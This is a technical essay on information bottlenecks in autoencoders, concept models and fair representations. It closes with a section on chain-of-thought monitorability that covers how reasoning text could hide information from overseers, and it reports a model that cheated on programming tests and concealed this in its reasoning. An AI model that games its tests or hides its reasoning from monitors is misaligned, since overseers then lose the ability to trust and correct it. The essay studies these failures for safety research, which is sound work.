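The simplest way to put a floor under the rate is to fix the variances of the prior and the encoder's noise at different values. Suppose the prior's variance is 1 and the noise's is 0.25. In one dimension, the rate is then ½(μ² + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) nats, which is at least 0.32 whatever mean μ the encoder outputs.

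As with any floor on the rate, the channel can meet this minimum without carrying information. If the encoder outputs μ = 0 for every input, all 0.32 nats are mismatch.

The committed rate helps because it reduces the extra penalty for sending information. Suppose that μ varies between inputs as a bell curve with a variance of 0.75. The average code then has a variance of 1 and matches the prior. The rate rises by 0.375 nats to 0.69 nats, all of which is now information. The code therefore carries 0.69 nats of information for 0.375 nats of extra penalty. With a perfect decoder, each nat of information removes a nat of distortion, so the loss is 0.32 nats lower than with an empty channel. Using the code now lowers the loss even if the decoder could model the data alone.

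For text and images, Razavi and colleagues use a sequence of codes. In their prior, each code value is correlated with the one before it, with correlation α, while the encoder draws the values independently once it has seen the input. For a sequence of n steps with several dimensions k per step, this gives

rate ≥ ½ Σₖ [(n − 2) ln(1 + αₖ²) − ln(1 − αₖ²)]

Their text model has two dimensions per token, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.4. For a sentence of 30 tokens, the formula gives a minimum of 2.7 nats, or 0.09 per token. The trained model had a rate of 0.2 nats per token, about twice the minimum. Its loss was 3.61 nats per token, compared with 3.55 for the same kind of decoder without a code.

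On CIFAR-10, the model scored 2.85 bits per dimension, compared with 2.83 for the decoder alone, with a rate of about 61 bits per image. Razavi and colleagues then fitted a second prior to the codes without letting it affect the encoder or decoder, and the rate fell by more than half. Since the codes had not changed, the drop came from reducing the mismatch between the codes and the first prior.

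The remaining information was at least partly useful. In a similar model of ImageNet photographs, images generated from the same code shared their background color and overall structure but differed in detail. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier given only the code identified the object in 68% of images when the rate was 92 bits.

The same architecture without a committed rate collapsed within a few thousand steps and never recovered. With linear annealing, the rate in these tests also collapsed as the penalty weight approached 1. Constant weights often gave either an empty channel or a very large rate.

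### Floors that leave a mismatch

*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of mismatch in text models. On the Yahoo texts, free bits and a lower penalty weight both prevented collapse, but the overall distribution of codes no longer matched the prior. When a developer generates text by drawing codes from the prior, some codes fall in regions that training rarely covered, and the resulting sentences can be ungrammatical.

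Their alternative penalizes only the mismatch and puts no penalty on the information. This keeps the channel in use but gives up the limit.

Demisse's λ-VAE weakens the limit in a less obvious way. It raises the encoder's standard deviation σ to a power λ before adding the noise, but still computes the penalty from the original σ. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the actual standard deviation is 0.25. If μ again varies with a variance of 0.75, the penalty is 0.69 nats, but the channel carries 1.28. On handwritten digits, the strongest setting raised the number of dimensions in use from 14 of 30 to 29. A designer who used the penalty to measure the channel would underestimate how much information it carries.

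### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

Instead of guessing the penalty weight, a designer can choose a rate and let training find the weight. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, did this for discriminators, networks that learn to tell real samples from generated ones and whose judgments train the generator. A discriminator that is nearly always right gives the generator very little gradient to learn from. They therefore cap the information that reaches the discriminator's final decision. After each training step, they update the weight:

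β ← max(0, β + α × (average rate − cap))

Here α is a step size. The weight β rises when the rate is above the cap and falls when the rate is below it. For example, take the linear model's direction with variance 4 and decoder noise of 1, whose rate is ½ ln(4/β). Let the cap be 0.5 nats and α be 1. Starting from 1, β goes to 1.19, 1.30 and 1.36, and settles at 1.47, where the rate equals the cap. This assumes the model fully adapts to each new weight.

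Telling real from generated samples takes 1 bit when both are equally common, so a cap below 1 bit rules out a perfect discriminator. Any mismatch with the prior also counts toward the cap, which makes the limit tighter than intended. Peng and colleagues report that the cap gives better results than fixed-size noise in imitation learning and image generation. The method suits their purpose because they mainly need a less accurate discriminator, and nobody has to read the channel.

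Whether the update settles depends on the frontier. On a straight frontier with a slope of 1, gradient descent changes the rate R and the weight β roughly as follows:

dR/dt = 1 − β

dβ/dt = α(R − cap)

These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. The rate overshoots the cap, the weight climbs above 1, the rate falls below the cap, and the cycle repeats. The rate averages out to the cap over time, but it may be above or below the cap when training stops. The swings die out if each further nat removes less distortion than the last. A squared penalty on the gap between the rate and the cap also makes them die out.

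*Taming VAEs* fixes the reconstruction error instead of the rate. Its method, GECO, minimizes the rate while keeping the squared error below a tolerance κ². The loss is rate + w × (error − κ²), and after each step

w ← w × exp(c × (error − κ²))

where c is a small constant and the error is a running average over recent batches. When the error is too high, w grows and reconstruction counts for more. Once the error is within the tolerance, w shrinks and training compresses the code. The paper's reason for this choice is that a designer can look at reconstructions and decide how good they need to be, while the right number of nats is hard to guess.

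With GECO, the mismatch between the average code and the prior was 45.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 725.2 with the standard loss. The two models had different reconstruction errors, so part of the drop may come from sending less information overall.

An error target keeps the channel in use only if the decoder can't meet the target without the channel. *Taming VAEs* deliberately leaves out decoders that can model the data on their own. With such a decoder, the rate could fall to zero while the model still met its target.

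### Noisy channels with a fixed capacity

A designer can also fix the noise and leave the encoder no control over it. Over d dimensions with independent noise, the formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of

(d/2) log₂(1 + signal power/noise power) bits

where power means variance. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, hold the total variance in each dimension at 1, so the capacity becomes (d/2) log₂(1/noise variance). To get I bits, the designer sets the noise variance to 4^(−I/d). For 3 bits in two dimensions, that is 0.125.

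If the encoder in this example doubled its outputs, the capacity would rise from 3 bits to 4.9. Braithwaite and Kleijn prevent this with a penalty that keeps the average code close to the prior, so their cap depends on the penalty's weight. At 3 bits, they had to raise that weight from 1,000 to 10,000. Rescaling every code to a fixed length inside the network would be more reliable, because training could not loosen that constraint to reduce another part of the loss.

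If the average code matches the prior exactly, the design sets a floor on the rate as well as a cap. The noise supplies only part of the required variance, so the encoder's outputs must differ between inputs to supply the rest. A decoder that can model the data without the encoder's outputs could still ignore them.

On handwritten digits with a two-dimensional channel, the mean squared errors were:

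| Capacity in bits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.73 | 52.89 |
| 3 | 37.04 | 36.98 |
| 7 | 27.78 | 29.79 |
| 13.3 | 26.01 | 31.38 |

More capacity always reduced the training error, but the test error was lowest at 7 bits. With only 600 training images, 3 bits was the best capacity tested, with a test error of 41.46, compared with 60.54 for a model whose noise could shrink until the capacity reached 13.3 bits. So the cap did limit what the model could memorize.

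More capacity doesn't always help. At 33 bits, the two-dimensional model's digits were not much better than at 13.3 bits, while a five-dimensional model with the same capacity generated much sharper ones.

### Discrete codebooks

A channel that sends one of K symbols carries at most log₂ K bits per symbol. The best-known design, the vector-quantized autoencoder (VQ-VAE), replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in a learned codebook of K vectors. With 512 vectors, each symbol carries at most 9 bits, so a grid of 64 symbols carries at most 576 bits.

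As Razavi and colleagues point out, the KL divergence in this design is fixed at log K if the prior treats all symbols as equally likely. The encoder puts all its probability on one symbol, to which the prior gives 1/K. The divergence can't fall to zero, but it also can't show whether the channel is working:

| Symbols in use, equally often | KL divergence | Information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
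| 512 | 9 bits | 9 bits | 0 |
| 16 | 9 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| 1 | 9 bits | 0 | 9 bits |

The lower rows are examples of codebook collapse, in which the encoder uses only a few of the available symbols. Collapse happens because training moves only the vectors that the encoder selects. A vector that starts far from the encoder's outputs is never the nearest to any of them, so it is never selected and stays where it is, while the vectors in use keep adapting to the outputs. The divergence stays at 9 bits even when the codebook collapses, so a designer has to count how often each symbol occurs to detect the problem.

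Developers commonly move unused vectors onto recent encoder outputs, or add a loss term that rewards even use of the codebook. Another remedy drops the learned codebook and rounds each coordinate to a few fixed levels. Three coordinates with eight levels each also give 512 symbols, and there are no learned vectors to fall out of use, although the encoder may still not use every combination. These remedies bring the information sent closer to the cap, but they don't ensure that the symbols are meaningful, because an encoder could use all 512 equally often if it sorted images by some irrelevant detail.

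### Limits on the average and limits on every input

Free bits and the weight updates control only the average rate over the training data. An encoder with an average target of 2 nats can send 200 nats about one input in a hundred and nothing about the rest. This matters if the overseer cares most about rare inputs. The average may also change on data unlike the training data.

The committed rate in a δ-VAE sets a minimum rate for every input, but it does not guarantee a minimum amount of information. A codebook's cap also applies to every input, including unfamiliar ones, because the decoder can never distinguish more than K cases from one symbol. Whether a noisy channel limits every input depends on how the network controls power. If it rescales every code to the same power, the rate for each input stays within the channel's capacity. If it controls only the average power, a rare input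 can use a much stronger signal and exceed that capacity.

### The distortion measure affects what the channel carries

What the information is about depends on what the encoder can see, what the decoder already has, and which errors the loss counts as distortion, not on a floor, target or hard cap.

*How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, published in June 2026, tested the effect of the distortion measure. The standard measure for images is the squared error of each pixel, but developers often add a perceptual loss, which compares features computed by an image-recognition network, or an adversarial loss, which uses a discriminator's score. The paper proves that these measures need no more information than pixel error, once the allowed error is rescaled to match. A recognition network can amplify a pixel difference only by a limited factor, so a reconstruction that is close in pixels is also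 close in features. The reverse isn't true, because two patches of grass can have similar features and quite different pixels. More reconstructions are therefore acceptable, so the minimum information needed can't increase.

The proof concerns ideal codes, so the paper also reports experiments on trained models. The experiments varied the neural share of the distortion from 0 to 100% at penalty weights from 0.1 to 5, and rescaled the gradients so that the distortion term as a whole did not become weaker. The rate fell in every setup as the neural share rose, across two architectures, two image datasets and three kinds of neural loss. A penalty weight that gives a suitable rate with one distortion measure may therefore give a much lower rate with another.

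A rate target removes that difference, but the distortion measure still affects the code. The paper held the rate at 20, 60, 100 or 140 with an update like GECO's, applied to the rate instead of the error. At each target, pixel error concentrated the precision in a few dimensions, while the neural losses spread it more evenly. The effect was small at 20 and larger at the higher rates. A simple linear model shows why the distortion measure matters. The best noise variance in a dimension is β/(β + 2c), where c is how much an error in that dimension adds to the distortion. At β = 1, a dimension with c = 4.5 gets a noise variance of 0.1, and a dimension with c = 0 gets a variance of 1 and carries no information. Changing the distortion measure changes c, so two channels with the same rate can preserve different details of the same picture.

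## Where does the information go when one route is limited?

The floors, targets and caps in the previous section each apply to a single channel. Such a limit restricts what information can reach the output only if every path from the input to the output passes through that channel. If another path exists, training can route information through it whenever that lowers the loss.

### The data-processing inequality

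Suppose the output Ŷ depends on the input X only through the channel Z. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof adds up the information that Z and Ŷ together carry about X, in two different orders:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Ŷ|Z) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(X;Z|Ŷ)

The bar means "given". By assumption, Ŷ adds no information about X once we know Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality holds for a decoder of any size.

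A bypass breaks the assumption. If the decoder also receives a second signal B, the output can carry information about X that isn't in Z, and the bound becomes

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z) + I(X;B|Z)

A limit on the first term doesn't restrict the second.

The second term can be large even if neither signal is informative by itself. Let X and B be independent fair coin tosses, and let the encoder send Z = 1 if they differ and Z = 0 if they match. Neither Z nor B alone gives any information about X, but together they determine it. An overseer who measured only the channel would find zero bits about X, even though the decoder gets the whole bit by combining Z with B.

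### Choosing what the code carries

Chen and colleagues use a bits-back argument to argue that the decoder predicts what it can without the code, so only the remainder goes into the code. They use this to let a designer choose what the code carries by controlling what else the decoder sees.

The decoder predicts each pixel from a small patch of neighboring pixels instead of from all the previous ones. The patch is enough to predict texture but not the overall shape of an object, so the code has to carry information about the shape but doesn't need to carry the texture.

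On handwritten digits, the code used an average of 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits when the same model had a decoder that saw no other pixels. The reconstructions kept the overall form of each digit, but the decoder filled in new local details, and the stroke width sometimes changed slightly.

This works only if the designer knows where the important information is. In OMNIGLOT's handwritten characters, small patches matter more, and some reconstructions lost the identity of the original. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the code often left out part of the color, probably because neighboring pixels predict color well. Chen and colleagues then gave the decoder only grayscale versions of the neighboring pixels. The code had to carry the color, and the reconstructed objects were generally easier to recognize. Both models used the same patch size, so the change in the code came from removing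 the color from those pixels.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is meant to pass information from input to answer only through concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing color and beak shape. It first predicts these concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Someone can inspect the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

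With no bypass, the data-processing inequality limits the output to the information in the model's concept scores, which can be much more than the information in the concepts themselves. Many of these models use soft concepts, which are continuous scores such as a probability of 0.83. A continuous score can hold far more information than a yes or a no. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a score carrying more information about the answer than the true value of its concept does.

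In an early demonstration, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021) trained a network to score pictures of digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which carries zero bits. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the scores held at least 0.11 bits about the answer.

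The first network was never trained on the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward helping with it. The information leaked because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance reflects other features of the image. Both scores correlated with the main direction of variation in the data, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

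In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict an answer that depended on three independent concepts, but gave it labels for only two. The model still predicted the answer almost perfectly, even though the true values of those two concepts were not enough to do so. When they added an unlabeled unit for the third concept, the unit did not reliably learn it, and information about the different concepts stayed mixed together.

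### A penalty on everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input. In a true bottleneck, a score would add no information about the input once the concept's true value is known.

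They penalize departures from this condition with a KL divergence like the rate, except that the reference distribution depends on the true value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the reference is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 3 for "yes" and at −3 for "no". The encoder's noise has the same standard deviation, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the center. A mean of 4 for a "yes" adds 0.5 nats, before weighting. Any variation in the score other than information about the concept itself adds to the penalty.

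The penalty worked well on simple images. In one test, models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that only weakly predict it. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 99.9% accuracy, while models that rounded each concept to yes or no reached 24%. The ordinary model's concept scores also removed 28% of the uncertainty about a variable that the concepts left out. The strongest penalty reduced that figure to zero and accuracy to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely on more varied data.

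### Recent measurements of leakage

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept models. The clearest results come from PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, each naming a part of an object. The concepts are not enough to identify the class, so high accuracy is a sign of leakage.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Accuracy on the class |
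|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | | about 12% |
| Three models with hard (yes-or-no) concepts | 98% | 9–10% |
| Three models with soft concepts | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | | 77% |

The soft models were about 60 percentage points more accurate than the true concepts allow. Their concept accuracy was nearly perfect, so a designer who checked only that number would have missed the problem. One of the soft models used the penalty from Almudévar and colleagues and still reached 72%, so at the strength used in this test, the penalty did not confine the channel to the concepts.

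The hard models stayed within the limit, but probably not because they lacked capacity. Forty yes-or-no values can hold 40 bits, and naming one of 158 classes takes only 7.3. Training on the true concept labels left little room to use the values for anything else. Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard concepts can leak too. On simple data such as digits, a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

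*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports a more direct test. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they had no connection to the image or the answer, and retrained each model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should fall to 1% accuracy. Two models with hard concepts did. A soft model, which normally learns its concepts from another network's similarity scores instead of human labels, still reached 65.3%, about the same as without shuffling. Park also took models trained on the unshuffled labels and set all their concepts to the correct values. The hard models improved, but this soft model got much worse.

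Low measured leakage doesn't always mean the limit holds. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one model had almost no leakage by two published measures because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. The leakage measure in *CBM-Bench* compares each score with its concept separately and then averages the results, so it would miss information that appears only when two scores are combined, as in the coin example.

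### Removing a sensitive attribute

Sometimes a designer wants a representation to carry everything useful except one attribute, such as a person's gender. One common method is to train a second network, called an adversary, to predict the attribute from the representation, and to reward the encoder when the adversary fails.

This method's weakness is that the adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on I(Z;S), the information about the attribute S, just as the distortion did in the rate-distortion diagram. The encoder can do well in training by hiding the attribute from this adversary, and a new classifier trained afterward may still find it.

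Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, replace the adversary with an upper bound on the information:

I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) + distortion − H(X|S)

The distortion here is the reconstruction error of a decoder that receives both the code and a separate copy of the attribute. Because the decoder already has the attribute, compression can remove it from the code without making the reconstruction worse. Chen and colleagues' image models use a bypass in the same way. Training can lower the bound because its last term is constant, but that constant is unknown, so the designer can't tell how much information remains.

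To measure how much information about gender remained, Moyer and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the finished representations. The data were census records, and the main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The last column of the table gives a minimum for the remaining information, calculated from the classifier's accuracy. Gender has an entropy of 0.91 bits in these data.

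| Method | Accuracy on income | Fresh classifier's accuracy on gender | Minimum information left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 75.2% | 67.5% | 0 |
| Adversary | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.40 bits |
| Variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method | 84.2% | 88.2% | 0.39 bits |
| Upper bound on information | 84.2% | 77.6% | 0.14 bits |

The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly, but the fresh classifier predicted it easily. Using the upper bound removed more information, though not all of it, with no loss of accuracy on income. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much better results reported for the adversarial method, and they say they may have accidentally built a stronger classifier. If so, that also shows how much the measured result depends on which classifier is used to test the representation.

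### Guarantees that cover only linear readers

Some removal methods guarantee that a linear reader, which computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, can't recover the attribute. If the average representation is the same for both values of the attribute, the average of any weighted sum is also the same in both groups. With a convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, replacing every score in a group with the group's average never increases the average loss. Since both groups have the same average score, no linear reader can have a lower loss than a constant guess.

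The guarantee doesn't extend to other readers. Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, and the attribute is whether they differ. Each bit averages ½ in both groups, so the guarantee holds, but a reader that compares the bits recovers the attribute every time. Even a linear reader with a cutoff can classify three of the four combinations correctly, which the guarantee doesn't rule out because accuracy is not a convex loss. Moyer and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. They could reproduce the variational fair autoencoder's published results with logistic regression, a linear method, but deeper classifiers recovered much more information about the attribute.

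The two-bit example is also a counterexample to a bound used in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2023). The paper's networks contain a layer of neurons that randomly output 0 or 1, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much information each neuron reveals about the attribute. The networks are trained with a penalty on the sum of these amounts, which the paper claims is an upper bound on the information in the whole layer. In the example, each bit alone reveals nothing, so the sum is zero, but the pair reveals one full bit. The proof assumes that a certain difference can't be negative, but in this example it equals −1 bit.

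Cerrato and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this problem by estimating the information in the layer's joint patterns. They tested both versions with a fresh classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. The joint version best balanced removing the attribute with keeping useful information. The single-neuron version did well on two datasets but removed the attribute less thoroughly on a third, a set of criminal justice records. The gap in the bound could explain that result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

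A fresh classifier can prove that information is still there, but when it fails, a stronger classifier might find the information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier they used to compute it.

### A narrow channel that stayed in use

These examples might suggest that a narrow channel beside a wide bypass will always fall out of use. Teng (2026), in *GRIP*, reports an apparent exception. The setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question with the help of passages from a document collection. Models often neglect the passages and answer from the question and what they learned in training. GRIP's remedy is to leave the question unrestricted and make the channel for the evidence very small:

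1. The system retrieves passages and extracts a short span of text from the best one.
2. A separate model checks that the passage supports the span.
3. A small network turns the span into four numbers and adds noise with a variance of 1.
4. The language model receives these numbers as a single special token, along with the full question and any earlier reasoning, and writes the next step.

The system does this twice per question. Teng puts the channel's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, GRIP answered 76.5% correctly, compared with 69.3% for a control that received the same kind of span as ordinary text.

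Teng then replaced the four numbers with random draws from the values that the channel normally takes. GRIP's accuracy fell by 35.3 points, while a comparable change lowered the control's by only 7.5. In GRIP, the replacement turned 35.8% of all answers from right to wrong and only 0.5% from wrong to right. This is good evidence against posterior collapse, because the accuracy of a decoder that ignored the channel would not have fallen. But the size of the drop measures how much the decoder relies on the numbers, not how much information they add, because a decoder trained to rely on the channel may do worse with a misleading signal than with none.

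Teng's second piece of evidence is weaker. The estimated information about the question in the evidence channel was 0.47 bits, against 11.2 in the control, which Teng takes as a sign that the channel carries what the question does not already supply. But the small network sees only the span, so by the data-processing inequality, the four numbers can't carry more information about the question than they carry about the span, which is at most the channel's capacity. A tight enough cap forces the estimate down whatever the channel carries. The results for different widths fit this explanation:

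| Numbers in the channel | Capacity if signal and noise are equally strong | Estimated information about the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 74.2% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.47 bits | 76.5% |
| 8 | 4 bits | 1.82 bits | 75.1% |
| 16 | 8 bits | 4.73 bits | 72.8% |
| No bottleneck | | 14.20 bits | 71.2% |

Most of the fall from 11.2 bits would have happened even if the channel had carried only information about the question. The remaining gap between 2 bits and 0.47 bits could mean that the channel tends not to repeat the question, or that part of its capacity is unused. The estimates are also rough, because Teng notes that the estimator is a loose upper bound whose bias depends on the number of dimensions, and the main comparison is between representations of very different sizes.

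The evidence can also bypass the four numbers. After each step, the system adds the span to the model's context as ordinary text, so the second step can use the first span in full. Removing this text lowered the score by 8.2 points. The second span reaches the answer only through the four numbers, since the system adds its text too late to matter. But a few bits can't encode a name or a date, so most of the content of a correct answer must come from the question, the first span or the model's own memory. The narrow channel probably helps the model choose between possibilities it already has.

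Teng tested only one base model, Llama-3-8B, so other models might use the channel differently. Because its capacity is small, the channel can lose the details that identify a rare person or place, and the model then often substitutes a more common one.

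## Do these results carry over to language models, and what would they predict?

The theory so far comes mostly from autoencoders and classifiers. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering has the same parts, except that one network serves as both encoder and decoder.

| Part | Variational autoencoder | Language model that reasons in text |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A network that turns the input into a code | The model while it writes its reasoning |
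| Channel | The code | The reasoning text |
| Decoder | A second network that reads the code | The same model while it writes its answer |
| Bypass | Earlier words or pixels, if the decoder sees them | The prompt, which the model can still read |
| Distortion | Errors in the reconstruction | Wrong or low-scoring answers |
| Penalty | β × rate | A charge for each token of reasoning |

Massoli and colleagues account for the bypass in their objective, I(Z;Y|X) − β × I(X;Z). The first term rewards the reasoning Z only for the information it adds about the answer Y once the prompt X is known.

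The table does not include the overseer. The overseer reads the channel, but the loss has no term for how well it can do so. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a transfer problem. Training shapes the reasoning to produce a high-scoring output, and a monitor then uses that reasoning to predict some property of the output. The usual training reward does nothing to preserve details that only the monitor needs.

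Suppose the overseer wants to predict a property A of the model's output Y, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, split the reasoning's information about the output into two parts:

I(Y;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|A,X)

Only I(A;Z|X) helps the overseer. Reading the reasoning provably raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(A;Z|X)), with the information in nats. The total information can be large while I(A;Z|X) is zero, for example if the reasoning determines every variable name in the program but gives no information about whether the program cheats.

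### Written reasoning also supplies computation

A serious objection to this mapping is that a model uses its reasoning to compute, while the theory measures only information. In arithmetic, the prompt determines the right answer, so the reasoning has no uncertainty to reduce and I(Y;Z|X) is zero whatever the model writes. According to the earlier account, any penalty on reasoning should then remove all information from the channel, even though the model may get the answer wrong without that reasoning.

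Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps the model can perform in a row before it has to output something. Once it has written a token, it can read that token and continue from there. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can perform up to T serial computations, instead of a number limited by its depth.

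Extra text can help a model even when it carries no information about the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked models to solve arithmetic problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Some runs put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the problem and the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, but it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. However, GPT-4.1 did not improve, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. Filler gives a model more places to compute in parallel, but unlike written reasoning, it does not lengthen the chain of steps.

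The objection applies to Anwar and colleagues' claim that if a task requires reasoning, the reasoning must carry some information about the output beyond the prompt. This claim fails for a model that always reasons correctly and gives the right sum. The prompt then determines the output, so the reasoning adds no information about it, even if the model could not have found the sum without writing out its reasoning.

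### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by defining information as only what a limited reader can extract. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader. The reader's uncertainty about Y given X, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average negative log-likelihood that any predictor in V can reach. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary conditional entropy.

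*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what Z adds for a reader who already has X. It can be written as

usable information = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

For example, a prompt might give three random digits, such as 7, 8 and 6, and ask for the last digit of their sum. The reader can do only one addition, using any two numbers it sees.

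| What the reader sees | Uncertainty, unlimited reader | Uncertainty, one-addition reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| The prompt | 0 | 3.32 bits |
| The prompt and a note that 7 + 8 ends in 5 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three digits leave all ten answers equally likely, so the limited reader learns nothing about the answer from the prompt alone. With the note, the reader adds 5 and 6 and gets an answer of 1. The note therefore carries 3.32 bits of usable information, even though it carries no mutual information about the answer beyond the prompt.

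Computation has created this usable information, although it cannot create mutual information under the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. A reader with unlimited time could recover a message from its encrypted form, but people and ordinary language software can use only the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a computed feature as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

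With this definition, the earlier account of penalties applies again. The note removes 3.32 bits, or 2.3 nats, of distortion. If it takes one token, and each token counts as 10.8 nats as in the earlier example, writing it lowers the loss only if β is below 0.21. A reader that can do two additions gains nothing from the note, so any penalty is enough to eliminate it. A more capable language model therefore needs the channel less, just as an autoencoder with a stronger decoder does.

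The change also weakens an earlier guarantee. A cap on the channel still limits how many bits it carries, but no longer limits how much those bits can help. Suppose the prompt is a long message with every letter shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. A reader that can undo a given shift, but can't search for the right one, needs fewer than 5 bits of reasoning to decode the whole message.

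Text can be useful to the overseer but not to the model, or the reverse. A plain explanation may still help the overseer after the model no longer needs it. A penalty on reasoning would remove that explanation, because the loss includes only its benefit to the model.

Measurements of usable information also need the right baseline. Anwar and colleagues estimate it by comparing the output's probability after the model's own reasoning with its average probability after several samples of reasoning for the same prompt. If every sample in the digit example contained the same correct note, the estimate would be zero even though the note helped. A comparison with no reasoning at all would show that benefit.

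### Language habits and limited exploration

An autoencoder's code starts out as noise, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with a working channel, because pretraining has already taught it to write text and use what it reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "natural language prior", meaning that models tend to use their reasoning text much as people use language. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) adds that reasoning training has so far shaped this text less than pretraining has, though that may change if developers scale up reasoning training.

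These habits may also protect against the full-copy extreme. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output. A model could earn this reward by writing out the whole output in advance, but they did not see this happen. They suggest this is because models habitually reason step by step and the output is not yet settled when the reasoning begins.

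Newer models may be less bound by habit. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text, which suggested to OpenAI that they might also struggle to hide things in it. Later that year, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI had not seen evidence of hidden codes.

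Reinforcement learning also explores less widely than the theory assumes. It strengthens what the model already tries, so it can't reinforce a hidden code that the model never tries, even one that would have a lower loss. One experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* is consistent with this. It started with a model that cheated on programming tests and concealed this in its reasoning. Training for more informative reasoning raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. Most of the gain came from reasoning that the original model would already have turned into correct code. However, the method penalized changes in how the model responds to a given piece of reasoning, which partly explains this result.

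Limited exploration does little to stop a length penalty from shortening a model's reasoning. When a model attempts the same question several times, some attempts are nearly always shorter than others, so training can shorten the reasoning gradually without the model discovering anything new.

### Tasks that need written steps

The difficulty of some tasks is a better reason to expect written reasoning to survive. Korbak and colleagues argue that in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory, because information has no other way to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

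Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this argument with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform without an interpretable step in between. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, they calculate upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the bound for the smallest model, but each new token allows another full pass through the network. These bounds reflect what the architecture permits, and the reasoning a trained model can do in one pass may be far shorter.

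How much written reasoning helps a model depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that transformers gain little power when the number of reasoning steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but gain more on sequential problems when it is proportional to the length itself. A tight cap on written reasoning may therefore make a hard task impossible instead of moving the reasoning elsewhere.

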